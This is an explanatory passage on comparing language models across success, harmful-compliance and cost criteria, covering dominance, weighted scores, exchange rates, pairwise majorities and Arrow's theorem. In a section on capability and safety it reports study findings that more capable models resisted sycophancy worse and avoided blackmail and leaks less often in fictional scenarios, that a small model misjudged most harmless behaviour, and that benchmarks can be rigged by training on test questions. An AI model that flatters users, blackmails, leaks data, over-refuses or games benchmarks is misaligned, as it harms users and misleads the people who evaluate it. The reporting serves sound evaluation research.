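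Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* that if X dominates at first order, everyone who prefers better outcomes has reason to prefer X. If X dominates only at second order, everyone who is also averse to risk has reason to prefer it. In this example, being averse to risk means that each further point of severity matters at least as much as the one before. Second-order dominance also implies that X's average is at least as good as Y's when each model is judged on its worst 1% of replies, its worst 5% or any other such tail. In the worst 1%, the average severity is 1 for X and 10 for Y.

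Penalising risk by subtracting the standard deviation from the mean score can contradict dominance. Suppose one model always scores 0, and another scores 0 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise. The second model never scores lower than the first, but its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 3, so its adjusted score is −2, below the first model's 0.

X would no longer dominate Y if Y caused its severe harm slightly less often, in 0.9% of replies instead of 1%, because Y's average severity would then be lower than X's. Second-order dominance also depends on the severity numbers. If the company regraded Y's harm from 10 to 5, Y's average severity would halve and neither model would dominate. First-order dominance uses only the order of the outcomes, so regrading that keeps the order can't affect it.

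### Tests on language models

Nitsure and colleagues applied both orders of dominance to language models. They scored the models' outputs for 5,000 samples from MixInstruct, an instruction dataset, on eight automatic metrics and combined the eight scores into one number per output. First-order dominance did not clearly rank the resulting distributions. The average scores of each model's worst outputs, which correspond to second-order dominance, separated the models more clearly.

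Exact dominance has to hold at every level, which is hard to confirm from a finite sample, so Nitsure and colleagues measure how far two models' results depart from it. For first-order dominance, they sort each model's outcomes from worst to best and square the gap between the models at each position. The *violation ratio* is the share of the summed squares that comes from positions where the supposedly dominated model has the better outcome.

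X is ahead by 9 in the worst 1% of replies, which contributes 0.01 × 9² = 0.81. Y is ahead by 1 in the next 9%, which contributes 0.09 × 1² = 0.09, and the rest are ties. The violation ratio for X over Y is 0.09/0.90, or 10%, so X comes close to dominating Y at first order. But squaring lets one large gap outweigh many small ones, so this relaxed version depends on the severity numbers, unlike exact first-order dominance. The method ranks a whole list by averaging each model's violation ratios against all the others.

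Nitsure and colleagues' main finding is that Flan-T5, a language model from Google, ranked close to last under both orders but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure based on how often a model beats its rivals. They attribute the difference to mean win rate not accounting for how badly a model fails. Flan-T5 also ranked close to last when ChatGPT scored the outputs, but this is weaker support than agreement with people would be, because ChatGPT's scores are also automatic judgements.

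Combining eight metrics into one number lets a good result on one metric offset a bad result on another. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) keeps the metrics separate. In its joint version of first-order dominance, model M dominates model N if there is a way to pair M's replies with N's so that, in every pair, M's reply is at least as good on every metric. Optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions with the smallest total penalty, measures how far the best pairing falls short of this. Rioux and colleagues based a significance test on this measure and used it to compare language models on several metrics.

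The joint test takes into account which faults occur together. Suppose M is both wrong and rude in the same 10% of its replies, while N is wrong in 10% and rude in a different 10%, so the two models tie on each metric. M gives a correct and polite reply 90% of the time and N only 80%, but N never gives a reply that is both wrong and rude. Neither dominates the other on the joint test, and a company could have good reasons to choose either.

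### Combining grades with measurements

Many comparisons mix measurements, such as accuracy, with grades, such as low, medium and high. Joint first-order dominance ignores the size of the measured differences, and averaging treats the grades as numbers. *Generalised stochastic dominance* (GSD) avoids both problems. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and Schollmeyer, 2022) uses it to compare classifiers, which are programs that assign cases to categories.

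GSD compares models using every function u that turns a set of results into a single value and meets two conditions. First, results that are at least as good on every metric must get at least as high a value. Second, if one improvement is at least as large as another on every numerical metric and spans at least the same grades, it must raise the value by at least as much. Model M GSD-dominates model N if M's average value is at least as high as N's for every such u. Nobody has to choose weights, because the comparison covers every way of valuing the results that the scales allow.

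*Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) defines the GSD-front as the set of models that no other model strictly GSD-dominates. The paper illustrates this with three classifiers, here called P, Q and R, on four data sets. Each entry gives accuracy and a training-time grade.

| Classifier | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 | Data set 4 |
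|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70, slow | 0.80, medium | 0.90, fast | 0.95, slow |
| Q | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
| R | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

Q beats P on every data set. Q and R each win on two data sets, so a rule that requires dominance on every data set leaves both on the front. But if we pair R's results with Q's in reverse order, R is better in one pair (0.99 against 0.96) and equal in the other three. R therefore GSD-dominates Q and is the only one on the GSD-front.

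This is a good reason to choose R if future work is drawn at random from the same four kinds of data. Q is still the better choice for a user whose work resembles data set 4, where Q scores 0.96 and R scores 0.75.

Jansen and colleagues prove that the GSD-front is never larger than the ordinary front, which requires dominance on every data set. They also compared seven classifiers on 80 data sets by accuracy, training time and prediction time, using grades for the two times because exact values depend on the computer. All seven classifiers were on the ordinary front, but only random forests, decision trees and k-nearest neighbours were on the GSD-front.

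That result describes only the 80 data sets, so they also built a test of whether a classifier belongs on the front for the wider population. The test compares the classifier with each rival and succeeds only if, for every rival, it rules out at the 5% level that the rival GSD-dominates the classifier. As with the joint test of C and E, the error rate stays at 5% and the test tends to be too cautious. A variant lists the rivals for which the evidence is strong enough to rule out dominance. It divides the 5% among the comparisons because the data determine which rivals are listed.

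They applied the variant to support vector machines, an established type of classifier that was not on the front in the sample. They could rule out dominance by four of its six rivals, but not by decision trees, which GSD-dominated it in the sample. The conclusion would hold even if 7 of the 80 data sets came from an arbitrary other source.

In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues used the same test to ask whether human writing still has something to offer over a language model's. For each of 50 openings from Wikipedia and Wikinews, they compared the human continuation with five by Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. Each of the five used a different *decoding strategy*, a rule for choosing the next word from the model's probabilities. The criteria were an automatic quality score and ratings from 1 to 5 by two of the researchers,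 who didn't know where each text came from.

All five comparisons were significant, so the human text belongs on the GSD-front, though it need not be the best. The evidence is thin, because the result holds only if at most one of the 50 openings comes from a different source than the test assumes. Garces Arias and colleagues don't weight their three criteria against each other, but one of them, the automatic score, is itself a weighted combination of predictability, coherence and diversity.

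### Finding a front with fewer comparisons

When people supply the comparisons, it makes sense to collect more votes on models whose status is still unclear. Shan and colleagues designed a method that does this in phases.

1. For each undecided model and each objective, it draws opponents at random from the full list and records wins and losses. The share of wins is the model's estimated win rate. The opponents include models that the method has already settled, so the win rate keeps the same meaning throughout.
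2. It calculates a margin for each undecided model. If a model seems dominated, the margin measures how clearly some rival beats it on every objective, using the rival's smallest lead. If a model seems undominated, the margin is the narrowest gap on which its own status, or a rival's status relative to it, depends.
3. If the largest margin is above a cut-off, the method settles that model by putting it on the front or rejecting it. It then recalculates the other margins from the same votes and repeats this step.
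4. When no margin is above the cut-off, it halves the cut-off and starts a new phase, which brings the votes for each undecided model and objective to about four times the previous total. It stops when one model remains, and that model joins the front.

The cut-off is about 6 percentage points of win rate in phase five and 0.4 in phase nine, always four times the error the method allows in a single win rate. A margin compares two win rates, so if both are within their allowed error, the margin is off by at most twice that error, and chance alone can't push it over the cut-off. The user chooses an acceptable risk. If it is 5%, there is at least a 95% probability that all the estimates stay within their allowed errors and the method returns the correct front. This guarantee requires every true margin to be above zero. A margin half as large takes about four times as many votes to resolve.

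Shan and colleagues tested the method on 73,135 arena votes about 35 models. The three undominated models on coding, mathematics and instruction-following were Gemini 2.5 Pro, a March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o and a preview of Grok 3. Adding general prompts and creative writing as objectives left the same three undominated. With all five objectives, the method needed 87 million comparisons on average, while the best of three simpler methods needed 1.4 billion. The gap was smaller on two smaller sets of votes, where the best alternative needed 1.2 times as many comparisons as the method for web search and 1.7 times as many for images. Every method found the correct set of undominated models in every trial.

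"Correct" here means matching the front in the recorded votes. The 87 million comparisons are repeated draws from those 73,135 votes, so they can't show how a new group of voters would judge the models. The log averages about 840 votes per model and objective, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of at least 1.7 percentage points, larger than the narrowest margin in the data (0.44 points). The experiment supports the claim that the method saves comparisons, but it is much weaker evidence that these three models were truly the undominated ones.

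The treatment of ties also affects the result. Shan and colleagues left out votes in which people called the answers equal or both bad, which made up 27.5% of the records for these models. When they counted each such vote as half a win for both sides, a fourth model, MiniMax-M1, joined the front. When they estimated the ties with a statistical model, MiniMax-M1 replaced ChatGPT-4o on the front. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 stayed on the front in all three cases.

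### What more data cannot settle

Someone still has to choose the criteria, because more votes can't show whether a company should care about instruction-following. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only undominated model in the arena data when the criteria are general prompts, coding and mathematics. ChatGPT-4o and Grok 3 become undominated again when instruction-following replaces general prompts.

The choice of test cases matters in the same way. Suppose C complies with 1% of requests for insults and 5% of requests for help with fraud, while E complies with 3% of each. If three quarters of the test requests are for insults, C's rate is 2% and E's is 3%, as in the company's table. If three quarters are for help with fraud, C's rate rises to 4%, E's stays at 3%, and C no longer dominates E. If customers' requests are closer to the second mix, testing more requests in the original proportions would only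 make the company more confident in a result that doesn't apply to its customers.

Even if the company measured the right criteria perfectly on the right cases, it would still be left with A, B, C and D. Jansen and colleagues recommend their method for checking whether a new algorithm might improve on established ones, and say its main purpose isn't to find the best algorithm.

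## Weighted scores and the exchange rates they contain

To choose among A, B, C and D, the company has to decide how much of one criterion it would give up for another. A *weighted score* builds that decision into a formula that multiplies each result by a weight and adds the products. The model with the highest total ranks first.

### From weights to exchange rates

For the company's three criteria, the formula is

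score = w₁ × success − w₂ × harmful compliance − w₃ × cost,

where no weight is negative and at least one is positive. Suppose harmful compliance falls by one percentage point while cost rises by x dollars. The score changes by w₂ − w₃x, which is zero when x = w₂/w₃. So w₂/w₃ is the most the company would pay, in dollars per 1,000 tasks, to avoid a point of harmful compliance. Any other pair of weights gives an exchange rate in the same way.

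Multiplying all three weights by the same positive number changes neither the exchange rates nor the ranking. The company can therefore set w₃ to 1 and express the score in dollars. It then needs only two numbers, the dollar value of a point of success and the dollar value of avoiding a point of harmful compliance.

| Point of success ($) | Point of harm avoided ($) | A | B | C | D | E | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
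| 2.00 | 5 | 120 | 95 | 110 | 98.5 | 96 | A |
| 2.00 | 30 | 20 | 70 | 60 | 36 | 21 | B |
| 1.00 | 5 | 30 | 15 | 40 | 20.5 | 28 | C |
| 2.50 | 15 | 125 | 125 | 125 | 112.5 | 100 | A, B and C tie |

The rates are easier to judge when converted to a price per event. A point of success means 10 more completed tasks in every 1,000, so $2.50 a point is 25 cents per completed task. If 1% of customers' requests are harmful, a point of harmful compliance means one more harmful answer in every 10,000 requests, so $15 a point is $150 per harmful answer. A company that expects a harmful answer to cost it thousands of dollars should use a rate much higher than $15.

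Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, assign dollar costs in this way to mistakes, delays and questions that a model declines to answer. They found that reasoning models offered the better trade-off between accuracy and cost on difficult mathematics questions once a mistake cost more than one cent. They advise people who automate meaningful work to use the most powerful model available, because errors are likely to cost far more than running the model.

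That advice depends on what else is in the score. A costs $20 more than C per 1,000 tasks and fails 200 fewer of them, so on those two criteria A is worth the extra money if a failure costs more than 10 cents. But A also has two more points of harmful compliance. At $15 a point, these add $30 to the $20 difference, and the break-even cost of a failure rises to 25 cents.

Real prices give similar break-even points. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), the two most accurate models reached 82.5% at an average cost of under $0.25 per task, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview reached 78% at $0.03. The extra 4.5 points cost at most $0.22 per task, so the more accurate models are worth the extra cost to a buyer who gains more than about $4.90 from each additional correct answer.

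### An undominated model that no weights select

D doesn't come first in any row of the table, and no other weights would put it first. A, B and C average 80% success, 2.33% harmful compliance and a cost of $40, which is better on all three criteria than D's 78%, 2.5% and $45.

Because the score is a weighted sum, the score of this average equals the average of the three models' scores. It exceeds D's score by 2w₁ + 0.17w₂ + 5w₃, which is positive for any weights the formula allows. At least one of A, B and C scores as high as their average, and so scores higher than D.

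The same thing happens to a real model in the oncology benchmark of Zhang and colleagues. GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were all undominated on guideline score and cost. Moving from GLM-5 to GLM-5.1 gained 0.3 percentage points for $1.66, or about $5.50 a point. Moving on to Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained another 4.7 points for $16.95, or about $3.60 a point. A hospital willing to pay for the first step would also pay for the second, so no exchange rate between these two criteria makes GLM-5.1 the best choice. (A gap of 0.3 points could easily be chance, so another run of the benchmark might change this.)

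Geometry explains why D never wins, whatever the exchange rates. Each model can be plotted as a point, with better results further out in each direction. The *convex hull* is the smallest solid without dents that contains all the points, and it includes every average of them. Combinations with equal scores lie on a flat plane, whose tilt depends on the exchange rates. As the plane slides in from the side of better results, it first touches the hull at the winning model. This point is always a corner, unless models tie, in which case the plane touches along an edge or face. A, B and C are corners on that side. D is also a corner, but it lies behind the triangle joining the other three, on the side of worse results, so the plane reaches the triangle first at any tilt.

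If the company can mix models, D also loses its place on the front. Sending a random third of requests to each of A, B and C would give the average of their results, which dominates D's. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) allows for such mixing by joining neighbouring agents with straight lines on its fronts of cost and accuracy. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) proves for two parties that, when mixing is allowed, every undominated policy has the highest weighted score for some set of weights.

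The mixture in that proof is a single random draw, after which the machine keeps the chosen policy. A company that drew once would end up with A, B or C, not the average. Splitting the traffic among them produces the average only if users don't resend refused requests. Those who keep trying will eventually reach A, which is the most likely of the three to comply.

Like E, D can still be useful as a fallback. If a point of success is worth $5 and a point of harm avoided is worth $1, D comes second to A.

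### Rescaling changes the exchange rates

Giving every criterion the same weight still sets exchange rates between them, and those rates depend on the units. With a weight of 1 on each column of the original table, C scores 48 and A scores 46. If the company records cost in cents per task instead, A scores 82 and C scores 66, because a point of success is now worth $10 per 1,000 tasks rather than $1.

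A common remedy is to rescale each criterion so that the worst model on the list gets 0 and the best gets 1. The company's success rates run from 68% to 90%, so B's 80% becomes 12/22, or 0.545.

| Model | Success | Harmful compliance | Cost | Total | Total without E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.545 | 1 | 0 | 1.545 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.091 | 0.667 | 1 | 1.758 | 1.667 |
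| D | 0.455 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.330 | 1.275 |
| E | 0 | 0.333 | 0.875 | 1.208 | – |

C ranks first with or without E on the list. B ranks above A when E is included, but the two tie when the company removes E, even though A and B haven't changed and nobody should choose E. With E on the list, success ranges over 22 points, which count as much as $40, so each point is worth $1.82. Without E, the range shrinks to 20 points and each point is worth $2.

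Adding a bad model can even reverse the order. Suppose a provider lists a sixth model with 70% success, 4.2% harmful compliance and a cost of $50, which A dominates. The range for harmful compliance grows from 3 points to 3.2, so each point counts for less, and A now leads B by 1.563 to 1.545. This breaks a condition called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, under which the order of two models depends only on how those two compare. The company can restore the condition by fixing the ends of each scale before it sees the candidates, for example at 0% and 5% for harmful compliance. (Averaging ranks or win rates wouldn't help, since these also depend on the list.)

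If the company ranks models by their weakest rescaled result instead of adding the results up, D comes first with 0.375. C has 0.091 and the others have 0.

Another way to rescale is to subtract each column's average and divide by its standard deviation. *Dynaboard* (2021), which describes a platform for ranking language models on several criteria, warns that extreme values distort the result. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model T5 scored 67 for performance, and a dummy program that always gave the most common answer scored 32. After rescaling, T5 still had the lower average, −0.07 against 0.10, because it used far more memory than the others. The dummy was fast and small, and it got full marks for fairness and robustness because its answers never changed.

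*Dynaboard* instead estimates exchange rates from the models on the list. It sorts them by performance and, for each pair of neighbours, divides the gap in the other criterion by the gap in performance. It then averages the absolute values of these ratios. For the company's five models, this gives $3.78 per point of success. Without D it gives $2.83, so including D can change how the other models are scored, even though no weights select D. The rate is higher with D because B and D are only 2 points apart in success but $15 apart in cost, a ratio of $7.50.

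These rates show what developers give up for performance when they build models, which may differ from what a user would give up. *Dynaboard* treats them as a starting point that users can adjust. In one of its examples, a user moves weight from accuracy to speed and memory, and FastText, a small program with 53% accuracy on the task, rises from last place to third.

### How much the choice of rule matters

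Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, measured how often common rules for choosing a model disagree. The work is a single-author preprint, so others need to check its figures. Ignatov took 96 published fronts of quality against one resource, such as computing time, and applied eight simple rules to each, including choosing the most accurate model, the one that uses the least of the resource, the one with the most accuracy per unit of the resource, and the one at the bend of the curve. On a typical front, the eight rules picked five different models, and the pick that used the most of the resource typically used 19 times as much as the pick that used the least.

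One of the rules divides accuracy by the logarithm of cost. When Ignatov multiplied the resource figures by 1,000, as happens when seconds are converted to milliseconds, this rule changed its choice on 94 of the 96 fronts. A change of unit also reverses the order of the company's models A and C. With cost in dollars per 1,000 tasks, A scores 90/log₁₀40, or 56, and C scores 70/log₁₀20, or 54. With the same prices in dollars per 100 tasks, A scores 90/log₁₀4, or 149, and C scores 70/log₁₀2, or 233.

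Ignatov also counted the undominated models that, like D, are not the best choice at any exchange rate. Their median share was 62.5% across a wider set of 117 fronts. This calculation assumes a constant exchange rate between the logarithm of the error and the logarithm of the resource. Using another scale can turn a straight line into a curve and so change which models come first at some exchange rate. None of the fronts includes a safety criterion, so the share could be quite different for a choice like the company's.

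### Counting capability twice

A weighted score can count one quality twice if two columns measure it. Suppose the company adds a test of moral knowledge, and each model's result equals its success rate. With equal weights on the rescaled columns, A's total rises from 1.5 to 2.5, B's from 1.545 to 2.09 and C's from 1.758 to 1.85. A moves from third place to first, although the company has learned nothing new. The undominated set stays the same, because a copied column can't change which models dominate which.

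This was a realistic worry in 2024. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models and compared it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Both were higher than the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, which was 0.68. But three bias tests had correlations between −0.37 and 0.33, and more capable models tended to be worse at resisting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear (−0.67).

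Later studies mostly find weaker links between capability and safety, though they measure different kinds of safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's standing in a popular arena and its safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures capability with two knowledge tests. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, capability correlated at 0.60 with task success, 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. With about 40 models, the two safety correlations were 0.34 and −0.16, but the samples are too small to show whether either really changed.

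*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) found that attacks succeeded less often where models scored higher on a general knowledge test (a correlation of −0.47 across ten models and ten languages). The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers removed average differences between models and between languages. General ability may therefore not cause the attacks to fail.

The way a safety test is scored can also favour strong or weak models. AgentHarm, which gives models harmful tasks to carry out with tools, counts a failed attempt as safe. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on three safety benchmarks, the small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score. It was also the worst at recognising harmless behaviour in another test, judging only 4% of the harmless records correctly. A company that combined AgentHarm with task success could reward competence in one score and penalise it in the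 other. Scoring favours strong models when testers require a safe answer to be helpful as well, for instance by explaining a refusal. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a recent move towards such definitions.

In *User-Defined Trade-Offs in LLM Benchmarking*, Gjorgjevikj, Nikolikj and colleagues (2025) present xLLMBench, a system that ranks language models by a user's preferences over criteria such as accuracy in a subject, model size, energy use and carbon emissions. When they removed correlated data sets to test how much the overlap affected the rankings, some models kept their ranks and others moved considerably.

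But a correlation isn't enough reason to drop a column. Models that complete more tasks might also refuse more requests for help with fraud, and the company would still want both. The company can ask whether it would care about a difference in one column between two models that tie on the other. If it wouldn't, the columns should share one weight.

### Choosing and varying the weights

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy alone gives everything else a weight of zero. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) objected to this because users have to deal with the drawbacks that such rankings leave out. They recommended that leaderboards publish figures such as model size, energy efficiency and response time, and ideally let each user set the weights.

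They describe two ways to find out what the weights should be. The direct way is to ask people what they would pay, for example to cut response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds with everything else unchanged. The company could ask its managers how much more per 1,000 tasks they would pay to cut harmful compliance from 4% to 3%, and then from 2% to 1%. If the answers differ, a single weight for harmful compliance misrepresents their priorities. Asking whether safety is "twice as important" as cost is much less useful, because the answer is meaningless until the managers know how many points and dollars are being compared.

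The indirect way is to record which models people use and look for weights that explain their choices. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that usage figures are often private and that people may choose without complete information. Sometimes no weights can explain the choices, as when the company moved from A to C and then to F, which A dominates.

Managers who can't agree on an exact rate may be able to agree on a range. Suppose they value a point of success at $2 to $3 and a point of harm avoided at $5 to $8. A comes first throughout that range, so they don't need to agree on exact rates. If the range for harm is $10 to $20 instead, A, B and C each come first in some part of it, and the managers have to narrow the range or choose by another rule. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues include a broadly similar sensitivity analysis in xLLMBench and report that their rankings were robust.

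### Whether savings should offset harm

Many people would object to putting a price on harm at all. In a weighted score, a large enough saving makes up for any increase in harmful compliance. At $15 a point, a free version of B that complied with 5% of harmful requests instead of 1% would score the same as B. Someone could think A is a reasonable purchase and still deny that any discount makes up for helping more people commit fraud.

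A common reply is that the company makes such trades whether or not it writes them down. If a point of success is worth $2, choosing A over B implies that avoiding a point of harmful compliance is worth at most $13.33, and choosing B implies that it is worth at least that much. Choosing B is also a trade between success and harm, because B complies with 1% of harmful requests and the company could reduce that to zero by deploying no model.

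But a choice implies only limits on the exchange rate, and sometimes no constant rate satisfies them all. Suppose the company values a point of success at $4 and chooses D. Preferring D to A implies that cutting harmful compliance from 4% to 2.5% is worth at least $35 a point. Preferring D to B implies that cutting it further, from 2.5% to 1%, is worth at most $4.67 a point. No weighted score of the original figures can satisfy both limits. Yet the choice makes sense if the company cares a great deal about getting below 3% and much less about going lower, so a person can reject a fixed price for harm without being inconsistent.

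The reply also doesn't settle who has the right to make the trade. The company keeps the savings, while the victims of a fraud bear most of the harm. When managers say what they would pay to avoid a harmful answer, they may be thinking only of fines and lost customers. Including the victims' losses would raise the price, but some people would still say the company has no right to accept those losses on the victims' behalf.

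Giving safety absolute priority would rule out the trade, but few companies could work that way. They would have to replace B with a model that complied with 0.99% of harmful requests, even if that model completed only 5% of its tasks. A fixed limit on harmful compliance is less extreme because it lets companies choose based on savings, but only among models that meet the limit.

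## Pairwise majorities and win rates: cycles and unstable rankings

Managers who can't agree on exchange rates between criteria may look for a rule that doesn't need any. The simplest is *pairwise majority*, under which one model beats another if it is better on more criteria than it is worse on. Each criterion counts as one vote, however large the lead.

### Five models and no winner

For the company's models A, B and C, the votes are as follows.

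| Pair | Higher success | Lower harmful compliance | Cheaper | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A | A, by 2 to 1 |
| B and C | B | B | C | B, by 2 to 1 |
| C and A | A | C | C | C, by 2 to 1 |

So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each model loses to another, so none is best or even maximal. This can't happen with dominance, which always leaves at least one undominated model. The cycle arises even though each criterion ranks the models consistently, because a different pair of criteria decides each comparison. The French mathematician Condorcet described the same problem in 1785 for voters choosing among three options.

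D loses to all three: to A on success and cost, to B on success and harmful compliance, and to C on harmful compliance and cost. (It could still be the right choice for some companies, since it is the only one of the five with at least 75% success, at most 3% harmful compliance and a cost of at most $50.)

A company can overlook a cycle if it compares models two at a time and keeps the winner. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The model left out of the first comparison always wins, so the company ends up with C if it starts with A and B, A if it starts with B and C, and B if it starts with C and A.

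With all five models, this kind of knockout can select E. Suppose the company takes them in the order C, B, D, A, E. B eliminates C and D, A eliminates B, and E eliminates A because E is safer and cheaper. The company ends up with E because it never compared E with C, which is better on every criterion.

A company that switches whenever another model beats its current one by majority could also go from A to C to B and back to A.

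### Cycles in published test results

Gordienko and colleagues looked for cycles in the MMLU results from HELM, a public project that tests language models on several metrics. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the figures don't show which model to buy today. These are the results for three of the models on formal logic.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
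|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The last result shows how crude the rule is, because GPT-3.5's saving of 0.17 bytes, which hardly anyone would notice, counts as much as GPT-4's 25-point lead in accuracy.

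They found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. But they searched every combination of three of the six metrics, across many possible trios of models, and counted a subject if it had even one cycle. In a separate test they fixed the models and metrics in advance, and pairwise majority gave a transitive ranking in 93.7% of 198,702 cases. The figure fell to 80.8% for sets of one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, which are closer to the company's mix of criteria. Cycles are therefore easy to find in a large benchmark, but a particular shortlist will often have none.

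Cycles become more likely as more models are compared. If three criteria rank three models at random, a cycle appears 1 time in 18. With nine models, random rankings produce a transitive majority only 14% of the time. The real metrics produced one 80% of the time because they partly agree with one another.

### Average rank, Borda score and mean win rate

A cycle can't arise if each model gets a single number. Three common methods calculate that number from the models' places on each criterion:

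- The *average rank* is the mean of a model's places, so lower is better.
- The *Borda score* gives a model one point for every rival it beats on each criterion. It is named after another eighteenth-century French mathematician, Jean-Charles de Borda.
- The *mean win rate* is the share of all these comparisons that the model wins.

When there are no ties, Borda scores, rank sums and mean win rates give the same order. A model in place r among n models on one criterion beats n − r of them. Its Borda score is its total wins over all k criteria, which equals kn minus the sum of its ranks. Dividing that score by k(n − 1), the number of comparisons the model is in, gives its mean win rate.

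| Model | Rank sum without E | Rank sum with E | Borda score with E | Mean win rate with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 9 | 6 | 50% |
| B | 7 | 8 | 7 | 58% |
| C | 7 | 7 | 8 | 67% |
| D | 9 | 10 | 5 | 42% |
| E | – | 11 | 4 | 33% |

Adding E breaks the tie between the three models in the cycle. C now ranks first, B second and A third, because C beats E on three criteria, B beats it on two and A beats it on one. The ranking changes even though the company has learned nothing new about A, B or C and has no reason to choose E. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as rescaling each column between its worst and best model did.

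Gordienko and colleagues found the same instability in the HELM data. For each subject, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, and then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least one pair of the original 15 switched order. In world history, Claude 3 Opus was third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. The added model was Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

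### Developers who enter many variants

A developer can use this instability to promote its own model. Suppose the list contains only A, B, C and D, and A's developer adds a slightly worse version of A, with 89% success, 4.1% harmful compliance and a cost of $41. A beats this variant on all three criteria, C beats it on two, and B beats it on one. A now has 8 Borda points, C has 7 and B has 6, so A has moved from a three-way tie to first place.

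The provider of B or C could do the same. A variant just behind a model loses to that model on every criterion, but loses to a rival only on the criteria where the rival also beats the original. If E is already on the list, A starts two points behind C, and A's provider must add three such variants to put A first.

This can happen even when no one intends to cheat, because providers routinely offer several sizes and versions of a model. A leaderboard can avoid the problem by calculating every win rate against a fixed panel of reference models. The order of two candidates then doesn't depend on which other candidates are listed, though it does depend on which models are on the panel.

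Win rates are harder than average scores to manipulate by training a model on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. On a benchmark of 24 reasoning tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under mean win rate and 13 under the average score. Memorising one test can raise an average a lot, but under win rates the most it can earn is first place on that test.

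### Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority can produce cycles, and average ranks depend on the list of candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule based only on rankings has some fault of this kind. With at least three models and two criteria, no such rule can meet all five of these conditions:

1. The rule works for any rankings that the criteria might produce (*universal domain*).
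2. It always gives a complete and transitive ranking (*social ordering*).
3. If one model is better than another on every criterion, it ranks higher (*weak Pareto*).
4. No single criterion settles every comparison regardless of the others (*non-dictatorship*).
5. The order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each criterion (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) restates Arrow's voting theorem for benchmarks, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. Each rule in this table breaks one of the theorem's conditions.

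| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | Social ordering, because of cycles |
| Dominance | Social ordering, because some pairs stay unranked |
| Average rank, Borda score or mean win rate | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Ranking by task success alone | Non-dictatorship |

The company's table is enough to prove a simpler version of the theorem, for rules that treat all criteria alike and all models alike. Under the fifth condition, the order of A and B can depend only on which criteria each one leads on. A leads on two and B on one. Since the rule treats criteria and models alike, it must settle every two-to-one split in the same way, which leaves three possibilities:

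- The model ahead on two criteria wins. A, B and C then form a cycle.
- The model ahead on one criterion wins. They then form the same cycle in reverse.
- Every two-to-one split is a tie. As with treating unranked pairs as ties, C would then have to tie with E, which it dominates.

Giving some criteria more weight doesn't help either. If success has more weight than the other two criteria combined, it alone decides between any two models that differ on it. If any two criteria together outweigh the third, the cycle remains. If the weight of success equals the combined weight of the other two, A beats B and B beats C, but A and C tie, so the result still isn't transitive.

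The theorem shows that no rule can meet the other four conditions for every possible set of results. Some sets of results cause no trouble. If one model leads on every criterion, for example, all these rules put it first.

### Diversity against stability

Arrow's theorem doesn't quantify how unstable a typical ranking is. Zhang and Hardt measured this for seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. They compared each benchmark's instability with its *diversity*, meaning how much the order of the models differs between its tasks.

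For n tasks and m models, let S be the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank sum and the average rank sum. Then

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m)).

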